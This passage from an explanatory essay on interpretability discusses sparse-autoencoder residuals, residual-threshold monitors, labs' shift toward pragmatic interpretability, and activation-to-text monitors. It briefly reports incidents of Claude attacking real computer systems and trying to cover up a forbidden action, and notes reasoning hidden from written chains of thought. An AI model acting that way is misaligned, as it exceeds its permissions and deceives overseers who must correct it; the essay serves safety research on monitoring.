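The direction of the error could be more informative than its length, since a missing feature should leave errors that point the same way each time. One way to look for such directions is to train a second SAE on the errors. But this extends the dictionary and has the same difficulty learning rare features. The feature in the example would appear only 1,000 times in a billion tokens.

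Auditors also learn little about the residual's effect by measuring it. In the invented refusal example, a monitor could reject every request on which ε exceeds 0.2, and the guarantee would then hold for all the rest without anyone understanding the residual. But if the dictionary's average unexplained share were near 20%, the monitor would reject almost everything, because an ε of 0.2 corresponds to an unexplained share of 4%. This approach is practical only if the dictionary is good enough on ordinary inputs and the auditors have proved the gain and the margin.

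### What laboratories now rely on

The two best-known interpretability teams have both moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly, using experiments to measure its progress.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The update does not show that the original aim is impossible, but it comes from the group that did the most to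 promote that aim.

The change also reflects a greater need for evidence from inside models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey also describes investigations of incidents in which Claude had done something unwanted, such as attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up a forbidden action. Investigators of such an incident already know that a problem exists, so they can test a specific explanation of what caused it. This is much easier than showing that a model has no problem anywhere.

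For monitoring, Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. It runs monitors based on them in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools don't provide an inventory either. A fluent description of an activation can leave things out, and unlike an SAE, it leaves no residual to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood" and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.
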